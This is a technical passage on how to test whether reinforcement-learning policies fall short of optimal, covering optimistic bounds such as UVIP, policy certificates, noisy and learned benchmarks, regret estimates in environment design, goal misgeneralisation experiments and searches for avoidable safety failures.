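Call V^up − V^π the reported gap. It is never smaller than the true gap. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction:

largest reported gap ≤ (1 + 2γ/(1 − γ)) × largest true gap

The factor is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no gap can exceed 100, so the limit is uninformative once the largest true gap is above about 0.5. The limit guarantees a reported gap of at most 5 only if the policy's true gap is below about 0.025 in every state.

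Tightening one step of the proof roughly halves the factor. The 2 appears because the proof adds the policy's gap in the next state to its average gap over the possible next states. But UVIP subtracts one from the other, and neither can be negative, so the difference is never larger than the largest gap. The factor is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Both factors describe the worst case. For an example of what UVIP may report in practice, suppose the robot faces the two lifts again and again, and spends one step choosing a lift and one step delivering or waiting. These are the exact values when it is about to choose:

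| Quantity | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy value | 18.9 | 199.0 |
| Optimal value | 23.7 | 248.7 |
| UVIP bound | 26.1 | 273.6 |
| Foresight without a penalty | 35.5 | 373.1 |
| R_max/(1 − γ) | 100 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.9, the largest true gap in any state is 6.3 and the largest reported gap is 8.4, so UVIP overstates the largest gap by a factor of 1.3. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.5, but the slack of the UVIP bound in the table grows from 2.4 to 24.9. A tolerance that is reasonable at a short horizon may therefore be impossible to meet at a long one, even if the policy makes the same mistake equally often.

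The inequality also gives a lower bound on the policy's largest true gap. If UVIP computes a gap of 5 at γ = 0.9, then some state must have a true gap of at least 0.5. UVIP can therefore confirm that a bug exists, which separate optimistic bounds can't do, because the policy's own gaps limit the slack in UVIP's bound. But this doesn't identify the faulty state, and it requires exact calculations.

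### What the UVIP experiments found

Belomestny and colleagues first tested UVIP on small problems. One of these, Garnet, has 20 states with random transitions and five actions in each state. They evaluated a series of improving policies, and the reported gap shrank to zero as the policies approached the optimum. In NRoom, a grid of connected rooms, they made a good policy act at random half the time in the third room. The reported gap rose in that room and changed only slightly in the others. This is encouraging because the inequality would have allowed one bad room to loosen the bound everywhere.

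They then tested continuous problems. CartPole's transitions are deterministic, so they added noise to the pole's angle to avoid a trivial case. UVIP reported a small gap for a simple rule that pushes according to the pole's angle and speed, and a large one for random actions. They also evaluated two policies for Acrobot, trained with standard deep-learning methods, and concluded that both were "good but far from optimal".

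The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because slack in the bound can also produce a large reported gap. At γ = 0.9, which they used for Acrobot, even an exact calculation would prove only that the largest true gap is at least a tenth of the largest reported one. They plot the gaps but give no figures for the slack on these problems, so the experiments don't show how close UVIP usually comes to the truth.

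The table shows running times on TwinRooms, a continuous world of two rooms, alongside those of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating a policy's own value. Times are in seconds, averaged over five runs.

| Training steps of the policy | UVIP | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 49 ± 66 | 74 ± 13 |
| 2,500 | 78 ± 78 | 121 ± 95 |
| 5,000 | 82 ± 108 | 110 ± 85 |

The times vary too much to say which method is faster. In any case, UVIP needs V^π as an input, so a tester may have to run both.

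### Certificates issued during learning

Dann and colleagues' learning algorithm issues a policy certificate, a bound on the gap, before each episode. To calculate it, the algorithm estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the agent's past episodes and works backwards from the last step. It computes an optimistic value for each state by adding a margin for uncertainty, and a pessimistic value by subtracting one. The certificate is the difference between the two values in the starting state. The margins shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action.

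The method assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and rewards between 0 and 1. All certificates are then valid at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε grows at most in proportion to

S·A·H²/ε² + S²·A·H³/ε

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the first term by four and the second by eight.

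Dann and colleagues tested a version in which each episode also has a context, such as a customer's background. Their simulated problem had 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, and the mix of contexts changed after two million episodes. The certificates rose sharply along with the true gaps, and the correlation between them was 0.94. However, correlation doesn't measure slack, since certificates that were always ten times too large would have a correlation of 1.

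In a second experiment, with a single step per episode, the correlation between the certificates and the true gaps was 0.88, but the certificates were often slack. When a certificate was above 0.2, the true gap was also above 0.2 in only about 42 per cent of cases. Treating every such certificate as proof of a bad policy would have been wrong more than half the time, because a certificate guarantees only that the gap is no larger than the certified value.

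The certificates cover policies that the algorithm itself chooses while exploring. UVIP works on any finished policy, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state. Belomestny and colleagues suggest that the gap UVIP reports could serve as a certificate.

A tester could apply the same reasoning to the logs of a finished policy. The logs of the robot that always takes the ramp contain no data about the lift. The optimistic value therefore has to allow for the best possible outcome from taking the lift, so the tester probably can't clear the policy.

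### Learned policies for inventory control

Inventory control is a good test case because researchers train policies for it and also compute bounds on the best possible result. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a learned policy that, as of October 2025, managed restocking for all products in Alibaba's business-to-consumer trade. The policy uses a lot of data about each product, and nobody has a formula for the optimal policy in that setting. Any claim about how far the learned policy falls short of optimal would therefore need a bound on the optimal value.

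*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) includes a simpler problem with a known optimum. The learned policy uses only the last 32 demand figures for each product, while the optimal policy uses the true distribution of demand. The learned policy's performance came within 0.5 per cent of the optimal policy's.

The optimal policy uses information unavailable to any policy that has to infer demand from past sales, so its result is an optimistic bound for such policies. A second benchmark policy was given the general form of the distribution and of the best policy, but had to estimate the distribution from the same 32 figures. The learned policy matched this benchmark exactly. Most or all of the 0.5 per cent gap may therefore be due to missing information that the learned policy could not have recovered.

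A better bound can also improve a policy's guarantee without any change to the policy. *Improved Asymptotic Approximation Guarantees for Continuous-Review Lost-Sales and Dual-Sourcing Inventory Models* (2026) studies shops whose customers leave if an item is out of stock. Earlier work had proved upper limits on the cost of certain types of policy. The paper combines such limits with a higher lower bound on the optimal cost to prove that the policies cost a smaller multiple of the optimum than previously guaranteed. These policies are standard restocking rules for a known rate of demand, not learned policies, but a loose bound can also make a learned policy look worse than it is.

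Brown, Smith and Sun also applied their method to an inventory problem where the distribution of demand was unknown and changed over time. They reported tight bounds for little additional computation. The penalty can be computed from any policy's values, so testers could try the same approach on a learned policy if they have a model of demand.

### When the guarantee is lost

The guarantee still holds if a neural network only supplies the penalty, but it can fail if the network's output replaces the bound. An upper solution has to satisfy its inequality in every state, and a network trained to satisfy it on average may fall below V* somewhere. Interpolated values may also fall below V*. Belomestny and colleagues limit the error by assuming that values change gradually between nearby states and that the selected points cover the whole space. Acrobot's state has six dimensions, so halving the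 distance between points takes about 64 times as many points.

In their continuous experiments, they took the points from the tested policy's own runs and argued that these cover the important areas. But a better policy might visit areas that the tested policy never reaches, where the bound depends on interpolation from distant points. A tester who wants to clear a policy should therefore add points from other policies or from random actions.

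Using too few samples causes two problems. Noise inside the maximum makes the bound looser, because an agent with foresight picks whichever action the noise favours. Noise in the outer average can push a single result below V*, even though the results average at least V* at the selected points. Belomestny and colleagues prove how large a safety margin the tester must add. The margin depends on the largest true gap, which is unknown, so in practice the tester must use an upper limit on that gap, which widens the margin.

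Any error in the estimate of V^π is harmless in the penalty, but the tester also subtracts that estimate to calculate the reported gap. If the estimate is too high by 3, the reported gap is too low by 3, and the tester may clear a bad policy. Subtracting a lower confidence limit for V^π is safer.

A bound computed in a simulator applies only to that simulator. If the simulated lift is always broken but the real one works, the tester may clear a robot that takes the ramp when it should take the lift. Small simulator errors can also add up over a long horizon. If the simulator understates every reward by 0.1, the bound may be too low by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

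An error in an optimistic bound is harder to detect than a mistake in a planner's route, which the tester can check by sending the real robot along it. The bound is a claim about every possible policy, so no single run can confirm it, although a policy that reliably beats it would prove it wrong.

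## When the benchmark is a noisy or learned estimate

So far, the tester has known the policy's value and both bounds exactly. In a random environment, the tester has only averages over a limited number of runs, and sometimes the only available benchmark is a neural network's prediction. The decision rule is still correct, but a tester who treats these estimates as exact can report bugs in an optimal policy.

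### How equally good rivals look better

Suppose a tester runs a policy and k rivals once each from the same state, and reports a bug if any rival scores higher. Suppose all k + 1 policies are optimal and have the same distribution of scores. If the runs are independent and there are no ties, each policy is equally likely to score highest. The tested policy comes first with probability 1/(k + 1), so the tester wrongly reports a bug with probability k/(k + 1). This is 50 per cent with one rival and 90 per cent with nine.

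Comparing averages over 100 runs makes the apparent wins smaller but no less likely, because each average is still equally likely to be the highest. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of nine rivals scores 14.9 above its own true value on average after one run each, and 1.5 above it after 100 runs each. With 100 runs each, the tester would still raise a false alarm 90 per cent of the time if the tolerance were zero, but less than 0.2 per cent of the time if it were 5. Delta can use a tolerance of zero only because its policies and environments are deterministic.

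### Comparing again on fresh runs

The solution is to choose the rival on one set of runs and test it on another. The tester runs all the rivals, picks the best, and discards those scores. The tester then runs the chosen rival and the policy again, calculates a confidence interval for the rival's average score minus the policy's, and reports a bug only if the whole interval lies above the tolerance. A rival that was lucky in the first set is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the second. The tester may still pick the wrong rival, but this can only cause a missed bug.

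Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, similarly use fresh runs to measure how an agent performs in its worst situations. They generate 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the levels with the lowest success rates. Then they run the agent again on those levels and report only the new results. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every level. By chance, the worst 1 per cent of levels would show a success rate of about 58 per cent in the first ten runs, but about 90 per cent in the fresh runs.

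### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single score, and d the amount by which the rival's true advantage exceeds the tolerance. The number of runs needed for each policy is approximately

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting the bug. For a 5 per cent risk and an 80 per cent chance, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. With σ = 10 and d = 2, n is about 309.

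| Comparison | Runs per policy |
|---|---|
| advantage 2 above the tolerance, 5% risk of a false alarm | 309 |
| advantage 1 above the tolerance, 5% risk | 1,237 |
| advantage 2 above the tolerance, 5% risk across 1,000 states | 1,120 |
| advantage 2 above the tolerance, 5% risk, paired runs with correlation 0.9 | 31 |

Halving the rival's advantage quadruples the number of runs needed, so noise adds to the effect of pessimistic slack. If a policy has a gap of 12 and the rival is 5 below the optimum, the rival's advantage is only 7. At a tolerance of 5, the tester then needs 309 runs of each policy for an 80 per cent chance of confirming the bug.

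The third row corrects for testing many states. At a 5 per cent risk per state, a tester who examines 1,000 bug-free states could expect up to 50 false alarms. Dividing the risk by the number of states keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent. This requires 3.6 times as many runs, or about 2.2 million in total for both policies.

Shortlisting states first usually takes fewer runs. The tester can run each policy 20 times in each of the 1,000 states, which takes 40,000 runs, and pick the 50 most suspicious states. If the second stage uses only fresh runs, the correction has to cover just those 50 states. The second stage then takes 773 runs per policy and state, or about 77,000 runs. The shortlist may leave out some bugs, but it doesn't increase the risk of false alarms.

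In the last row, the tester gives both policies the same random events in each pair of runs. If bad traffic lowers both scores, its effect largely cancels out of the difference. The tester still compares averages over many pairs, rather than reporting a seed-bug after a single pair.

These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Adding runs until the interval lies above the tolerance raises the risk of a false alarm above 5 per cent, unless the tester uses a method designed for repeated checks.

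### Why a learned value function is not a bound

Reinforcement-learning programs often train a network, called a critic, to predict the total reward from each state. Using its prediction as the benchmark requires no further runs, but many critics predict V^π, the value of the policy in training, rather than V*. The delivery robot that takes a detour scores 12 where 16 is possible. A perfect critic of this kind predicts 12, so the computed gap is zero and the tester misses the detour.

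Other methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the best achievable total for each action and use the highest estimate as the value of the state. This value is meant to approximate V* but tends to be too high. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) points out that optimisation favours actions whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 50, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate is then 57.7 on average. A tester who used the highest estimate as the benchmark, with a tolerance of 5, would usually report a bug in an optimal policy.

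The excess can also accumulate, because such methods calculate the value of each state from the estimated values of the states that follow. If every step adds the same excess, the total is 1/(1 − γ) times the excess from one step, or ten times at γ = 0.9.

An estimate that is too high on average may still be too low in a particular state, so it isn't an optimistic bound. If the robot never took the lift during training, for example, the network may underestimate the value of taking it, which would hide the bug.

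The network's errors are likely to be largest in states that training rarely visited. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.3 in common states and 5 in rare ones, and the tester knows V^π. With a tolerance of 5, the tester almost never wrongly reports an optimal policy as suboptimal in a common state, but does so in 16 per cent of rare states. If the policy has a gap of 8 in a rare state, the tester misses it 27 per cent of the time. A learned policy is also most likely to fail in rare states, because it had little practice there. A low average error over ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that the network is a good benchmark.

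A learned value function can still help the tester find promising states. It also provides a second policy for comparison, the one that always takes the action with the highest predicted value. If the tester measures that policy on fresh runs, errors in the value function can make the policy worse but can't make its measured value misleading.

### A worked case: how close to optimal is a patrol schedule?

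Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho propose a monitor that estimates how close a policy is to optimal while the agent is still learning. In their example, a police department assigns a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts. Each pairing of shift and location is a state, giving 18 states with three possible actions in each. The reward for a shift lies between 0 and 3, depending on how serious a crime the patrol spots.

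The monitor records every state, action, reward and next state. It randomly assigns 5 per cent of these records to a calibration set, uses that set to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities, and computes the policy that would be best if the estimates were right. It then uses the other 95 per cent to estimate that policy's value. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the errors that made the policy look good from also inflating its estimated value.

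The monitor also estimates the bias and standard deviation of each value that it calculates. It subtracts the bias and adds or subtracts two standard deviations to get a 95 per cent interval. Dividing the tested policy's value by that of the calibrated policy, which stands in for the optimum, gives the optimality ratio. Its limits are

lowest ratio = lower limit for the tested policy / upper limit for the calibrated policy

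highest ratio = upper limit for the tested policy / lower limit for the calibrated policy, but at most 1

Suppose the interval is 66 to 74 for the tested policy and 75 to 85 for the calibrated one. The ratio of the first to the second then lies between 66/85 = 0.78 and 74/75 = 0.99. In the patrol example, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho accept a policy if the lowest ratio is at least 0.5 and the highest is at least 0.7 in every state. They also require the estimated bias to be below 5 per cent of the value and the standard deviation to be below 2 per cent.

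The main problem is that the calibrated policy is used in place of the optimal one, though its value is only a pessimistic bound on V*. The highest ratio is therefore still a valid upper bound, apart from sampling error, and if it were low, that would be good evidence of a bug. But the lowest ratio isn't a valid lower bound, because V* may be far above the calibrated policy's upper limit. If V* were 140 in the example and the tested policy's value were 70, the true ratio would be 0.5, below the reported minimum of 0.78. The monitor's claim that a policy is "not too far from the optimum" depends on this lowest ratio.

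Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho's results show a sign of this problem. As records accumulated, the new interval for the ratio didn't always lie within the previous one, which they attribute to improvements in the calibrated policy. The optimum doesn't change in their setting, so the earlier intervals measured the distance to a weaker policy.

If the calibrated policy is worse than the tested one, the lower limit on the ratio can exceed the upper limit. With intervals of 66 to 74 for the tested policy and 56 to 64 for the calibrated one, the lower limit is 66/64 = 1.03, but the upper limit is capped at 1. This suggests that the calibrated policy is too weak to serve as a benchmark.

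The method also requires data on every action in every state. The patrol example has 54 such combinations, and a log of 1,000 transitions leaves only 50 for the calibration set, too few to include them all. A log from a finished policy that always takes the same action in a given state would cover at most 18 combinations, however long it was. Even one observation of each combination is hardly enough, because the formulas for the bias and standard deviation leave out terms that matter when any combination has few observations.

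The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the estimated values are normally distributed, which can be badly wrong if a large reward is rare. Suppose a serious crime occurs in 1 of every 200 shifts at the docks. A log of 50 shifts has a 78 per cent chance of containing no serious crimes, in which case the interval doesn't account for them. The 95 per cent confidence also applies only to a single check of one state, but the monitor checks 18 states repeatedly as the log grows.

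Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho assume non-negative rewards to keep the ratio simple, but the ratio still depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If a patrol policy earns 6 over six shifts and the best possible policy earns 12, the ratio is 50 per cent. Adding 1 to the reward for every shift raises the totals to 12 and 18 and the ratio to 67 per cent, although the patrols are the same. The gap is 6 in both cases, so a tolerance in units of reward is easier to interpret.

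The experiment illustrates the ratio with one sample run and doesn't compare the intervals with the exact optimum, although the optimum could be computed for only 18 states. It therefore doesn't show how often the intervals contain the true ratio.

### Choosing training levels by their estimated gap

Researchers also estimate gaps in unsupervised environment design, where a program chooses the situations, called levels, in which an agent trains. A level might be a maze with a particular arrangement of walls. Many of these programs are designed to choose levels where the agent's gap, called regret in this field, is largest.

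In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) explain why a low score isn't a good enough reason to choose a level. A program that minimises the agent's score can build mazes with unreachable goals, which teach the agent nothing and leave no gap between its score and the optimal one.

PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main agent, and estimates the main agent's gap from the optimal return as the antagonist's return minus the main agent's. The level generator earns reward for levels where the antagonist does well and the main agent doesn't. In a hard test maze that neither agent had seen in training, PAIRED's main agent reached the goal in 18 per cent of trials. Agents trained on random mazes, or on mazes built to minimise their score, never reached it.

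The antagonist's average return is a pessimistic bound, so it makes the estimated gap too low if the antagonist hasn't learned to solve the level. But PAIRED subtracts the main agent's average return from the antagonist's best single run. In the coin-guessing game, where the optimal value is 0.5, an antagonist that plays five times has a 97 per cent chance of guessing correctly at least once. Its best run then scores 1, and an optimal main agent appears to have a gap of 0.5. This can't happen in a deterministic environment, because no run can beat the optimum.

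Dennis and colleagues also prove that the main agent minimises its largest gap if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the level generator together do as well as possible against the main agent. They acknowledge that training several agents at once may never reach one.

*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) applies the idea to a program that learns a new training algorithm. The antagonist is an agent trained on the same level with a standard algorithm. If the standard algorithm also does badly on that level, the estimated gap is again too low.

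Other methods avoid training an antagonist by using the critic. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes two such scores. One is positive value loss. At each step t of a run, the program calculates how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted:

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

It adds up these surprises from step t to the end of the run, giving less weight to later ones. It then replaces negative sums with zero and averages the results over the run. This score can mislead because it compares the policy with predictions of the policy's own performance. If an agent never finds the goal and the critic has learned to predict this, there are no surprises and the score is zero, even if a short route exists. If success depends on luck, every lucky run produces a positive score, even for an optimal agent.

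The other score, maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, averages the difference between R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, and the critic's prediction at each step:

MaxMC = average over the run of ( R_max − V(s_t) )

As a benchmark, the highest return the agent has achieved on a level doesn't fall when the current policy gets worse. But it is too low if the agent has never done well on the level, and it may be too high if one run was lucky. Errors in the critic also affect the result.

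*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that both scores performed poorly when a level generator optimised them directly. It proposes a score that also considers states the agent reaches during the run. Suppose the agent has collected a reward of 3 when it reaches some state, and its policy has a value of 12 from there. In a deterministic environment, a total of 15 is then achievable from the start. If the policy's value from the start is only 10, it falls short of the optimal value by at least 5.

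This is a valid lower bound on the gap as long as the values are exact. But if the policy is really worth 7 from the later state and the critic predicts 12, the gap of 5 doesn't exist. Taking the highest total along the run makes this more likely, since it favours states that the critic overestimates. The paper acknowledges that overestimation can invalidate the bound. In its experiments, the final score, which also aims to balance bias against variance, still worked better than the older scores.

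| Score | Stand-in for the optimal value | Gap looks too small when | Gap looks too large when |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | the antagonist's best run | the antagonist can't solve the level | the best run was lucky |
| Positive value loss | outcomes better than the critic predicted | the agent always fails and the critic expects it | lucky runs or critic errors produce surprises |
| MaxMC | the highest return so far | the agent has never done well on the level | the highest return was lucky, or the critic underrates the policy |
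| Highest total along the run | rewards so far plus the critic's prediction | the run doesn't pass through a better state | the critic overrates a state on the run |

### What these scores measure in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested positive value loss and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulation in which robots use distance sensors to drive around obstacles to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, 250 in each of ten ranges of success rate from 0 to 1. They compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate p and with p(1 − p), which they call learnability. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always or never succeeds.

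MaxMC was slightly correlated with the success rate and not at all with learnability. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability, but varied so much that it also favoured levels the agent had already mastered. On a solvable level where the agent either succeeds or fails, the gap is 1 − p if we ignore discounting, where p is the success rate. A score that rises with the success rate therefore tends to be lower where the gap is larger.

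Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic caused the pattern they found, because the robot sees only part of its surroundings and its value is hard to predict. Two examples show how this could happen. If the agent always reaches the goal but the critic predicts 0.7, MaxMC gives a score of 0.3 although the gap is zero. If the agent always fails on a solvable level and the critic predicts 0, the score is zero although the gap is 1.

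They also trained an agent on levels chosen by 1 − p, using only solvable levels. It was much more robust than agents trained with the usual scores, which suggests that the problem was the estimates rather than the idea of choosing levels with a large gap. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly, because 1 − p is 1 on an unsolvable level even though the gap is zero.

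The paper's own method, Sampling For Learnability, trains on levels where p(1 − p) is high. It did about as well as the version with perfect information about solvability, perhaps partly because it needs no separate estimate of the optimum. In a deterministic level, a single success proves that the goal is reachable, so a level where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails has a positive gap.

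Learnability isn't enough on its own for testing, though, because it is zero on a solvable level where the agent always fails, which is where the gap is largest. Ignoring such levels may be reasonable in training, since an agent that never succeeds has little to learn from, but a tester who ignored them would miss the worst bugs. The study also covered only deterministic environments with two outcomes, so its correlations may not hold for other kinds of task.

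Later work has not settled how best to estimate the gap. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge, because it can direct training towards levels where the agent fails through bad luck and away from more informative ones. *PACE* (2026) notes that replacing the critic's predictions with results from actual runs removes one source of bias but adds noise and computing time. It argues for choosing levels by a direct signal of the agent's learning progress. That may be a good way to train an agent, but it doesn't measure the gap, because an agent that has stopped improving may still be far from optimal.

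### Finding levels that expose the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated gaps with exact ones in an experiment on goal misgeneralisation, where an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy that runs to that corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

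Training on average reward does little to correct this if the mazes that reveal it are rare. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 of every 1,000 mazes, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.001. But the gap in one of those mazes may be close to 1, so a program that searches for large gaps should find such mazes and use them more often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three environments, each played on a 13-by-13 grid:

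| Environment | Intended goal | Goal the agent may learn instead | Revealing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish in different places |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, using one key for each | collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

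They varied the proportion of revealing levels in the training supply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried supplies with no revealing levels and with only revealing levels. The baseline was domain randomisation, which trains on levels drawn at random from this supply. They compared it with two methods that favour levels with a large estimated gap. Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps the levels with the largest estimated gaps and trains on them again. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small changes to the ones it keeps. In the main experiments, these changes couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

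Both methods used two versions of the gap. The estimated version subtracted the agent's current average return from its highest return so far on the same level. The exact version used the true optimum instead of the highest return. For the cheese environments, a shortest-path algorithm found the distance d to the cheese, which gives an optimal value of γ^(d−1). For Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The agent's return was still an average over runs, so the exact version also contained some sampling error.

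After training, each agent was tested on 256 levels from the revealing distribution. With domain randomisation, about 10 per cent of training levels had to be revealing for agents to learn the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Below those proportions, agents had still learned to perform well on ordinary levels, but they pursued the wrong goal on revealing ones.

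In Cheese in the Corner, all the gap-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with the exact optimum was the most reliable combination, performing well in all three environments at every positive proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with the estimated optimum was generally the least reliable of the gap-based methods.

The quality of the estimate mattered most in Keys and Chests. With the estimated optimum, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation, and the program selected revealing levels no more often than they occurred in the supply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance when there are only three chests to find. The estimate, which is the highest return so far, is then far below the optimum.

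Made-up numbers show how this can reverse the ranking of two levels. Assume that the optimal return is 3 on both:

| Level | Current average return | Highest return so far | Estimated gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Revealing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The program would choose the ordinary level, although the other level's gap is more than three times as large. ACCEL would then make variations of the wrong level, which may be why the poor estimate hurt its performance more than PLR's.

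Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of such errors in the ideal version of the method. If the agent can see the whole level, the lowest achievable value of its largest gap is zero. Training that brings the largest gap within 0.05 of that minimum therefore keeps the average gap at or below 0.05 on any mixture of the available levels. If the program that searches for the worst levels can fall short of the true maximum by 0.3, the bound rises to 0.35. An error of up to η in every estimated gap can cause a shortfall of up to 2η, because the estimate may be η too low for the worst level and η too high for another.

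A good estimate doesn't help with levels that the program never considers. When the supply contained no revealing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if it could create them by changing other levels. A tester likewise needs both a reliable benchmark and a way to generate situations in which the policy fails.

Dropping the benchmark worked worst. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same kinds of program choose levels with the lowest return instead of the largest gap. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

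The experiments used small mazes in which a program can compute the exact optimum, and the reward always reflected the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in the same maze and found some where agents trained with gap-based methods still failed. For larger problems, they suggest estimating the optimum with a separate policy or a value network, though only the separate policy would give a tester a bound.

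## Testing whether a safety failure was avoidable

In safety testing, a policy's value is often its probability of avoiding a crash or some other forbidden event. A crash is evidence of a bug only if another policy could have lowered the risk from the same state.

Suppose a tester runs a driving policy from 1,000 states in a deterministic simulator, and the car crashes from 100 of them. Forty of these crashes were avoidable, and the other 60 would have happened under any policy. The tester doesn't know which crashes were avoidable, so they search for a safe alternative from each of the 100 states. The search finds one for 25 states, proves that none exists for 45, and runs out of time on the remaining 30, 15 of which were avoidable.

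| What the tester reports as a bug | Reports | False alarms | Missed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| every crash | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| every crash not proven unavoidable | 55 | 15 | 0 |
| only crashes proven avoidable | 25 | 0 | 15 |

A tester who counts every crash as a bug wrongly includes 60 hopeless states. That count would also fall if the next test happened to include fewer hopeless states, even if the policy hadn't improved. If the tester instead excuses every unproven case, they miss 15 of the 40 bugs. Using the three verdicts, the tester can report that there are between 25 and 55 bugs.

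Even when failure is unavoidable from the current state, the policy may have caused it by entering that state. The tester has to examine earlier decisions to find out.

### Searching for a safe alternative

Jain and colleagues developed a three-stage test that searches for runs that end in failure, checks whether a safe policy existed from the states along each run, and then looks for the decision that made failure unavoidable. The test considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. A state is safe if some policy avoids failure under every possible outcome.

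This worst-case rule can give a different result from comparing crash probabilities. Suppose that, starting from some state, the best policy crashes in 1 of 1,000 runs and the tested policy crashes in 900. Their crash probabilities differ by 0.899, but the worst-case rule doesn't count the state as a bug because no policy is certain to avoid a crash.

To find unsafe runs, the program follows the policy and, for each action, picks the possible outcome closest to failure by a simple measure of distance. If several outcomes tie, it can search further ahead before choosing. The resulting run may be very unlikely, but under the worst-case rule it only has to be possible.

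The second stage needs a search that decides whether a state is safe. The most effective one in Jain and colleagues' tests was TarjanSafe, which tries the available actions one at a time and follows every possible outcome of each. It rejects an action if any outcome leads to an unsafe state. If the outcomes only lead around a loop that never reaches failure, TarjanSafe counts the loop as safe.

Considering only safety makes it easier to find a safe alternative, but the alternative may be useless. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a corridor where a forklift might hit it, however carefully it drives. Waiting at the edge forever is safe, so every policy that crosses has a bug under this objective. Jain and colleagues defend the objective as a focused test of one important aspect of performance. A tester who also cares about deliveries could count a missed deadline as a failure.

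### Locating the faulty decision

Suppose a truck must not drive past the end of a road. At each step it either accelerates or brakes, which changes its speed by one unit, and then moves that many metres. The learned policy makes this run:

| Step | Metres left | Speed | Metres needed to stop | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 3 | accelerate |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | accelerate |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | brake |

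At step 3 the truck brakes to a speed of 4, moves four metres and passes the end of the road. Braking was the right choice, but it came too late. The fault is the acceleration at step 2, when the truck could still have stopped. The states at steps 1 and 2 are both bugs because a safe policy existed from each, but only the decision at step 2 needs to change.

Jain and colleagues search for faults backwards from the end of a run and store what they learn about each state for reuse in later checks. A run can contain more than one fault if the environment is random. For example, a car may take a bend so fast that it could skid into a wall, get through by luck, and then make another mistake further on.

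The worst-case rule also affects which decision counts as the fault. If the truck's brakes could fail at any step, the analysis would have to allow for them failing every time. Every state in which the truck was moving would then be unsafe, and the fault would be the decision to start driving. If the brakes rarely failed, comparing crash probabilities would still show that the acceleration at step 2 was mostly to blame.

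### Limiting departures from the learned policy

Jain and colleagues also tried a restricted search, in which the alternative policy can differ from the learned one in at most r decisions on any run. If the search succeeds with r = 1, changing at most one decision per run is enough to avoid failure, which is useful when repairing the policy.

Any alternative the restricted search finds is a safe policy, so finding one confirms a bug, but the search can miss bugs that take more than r departures to avoid. In the truck example, one departure is enough if the learned policy keeps braking after its first correction and then stays parked. If the learned policy accelerates at every opportunity, the alternative has to depart from it at every step, even after the truck has stopped, so no finite r is large enough even though a safe policy exists.

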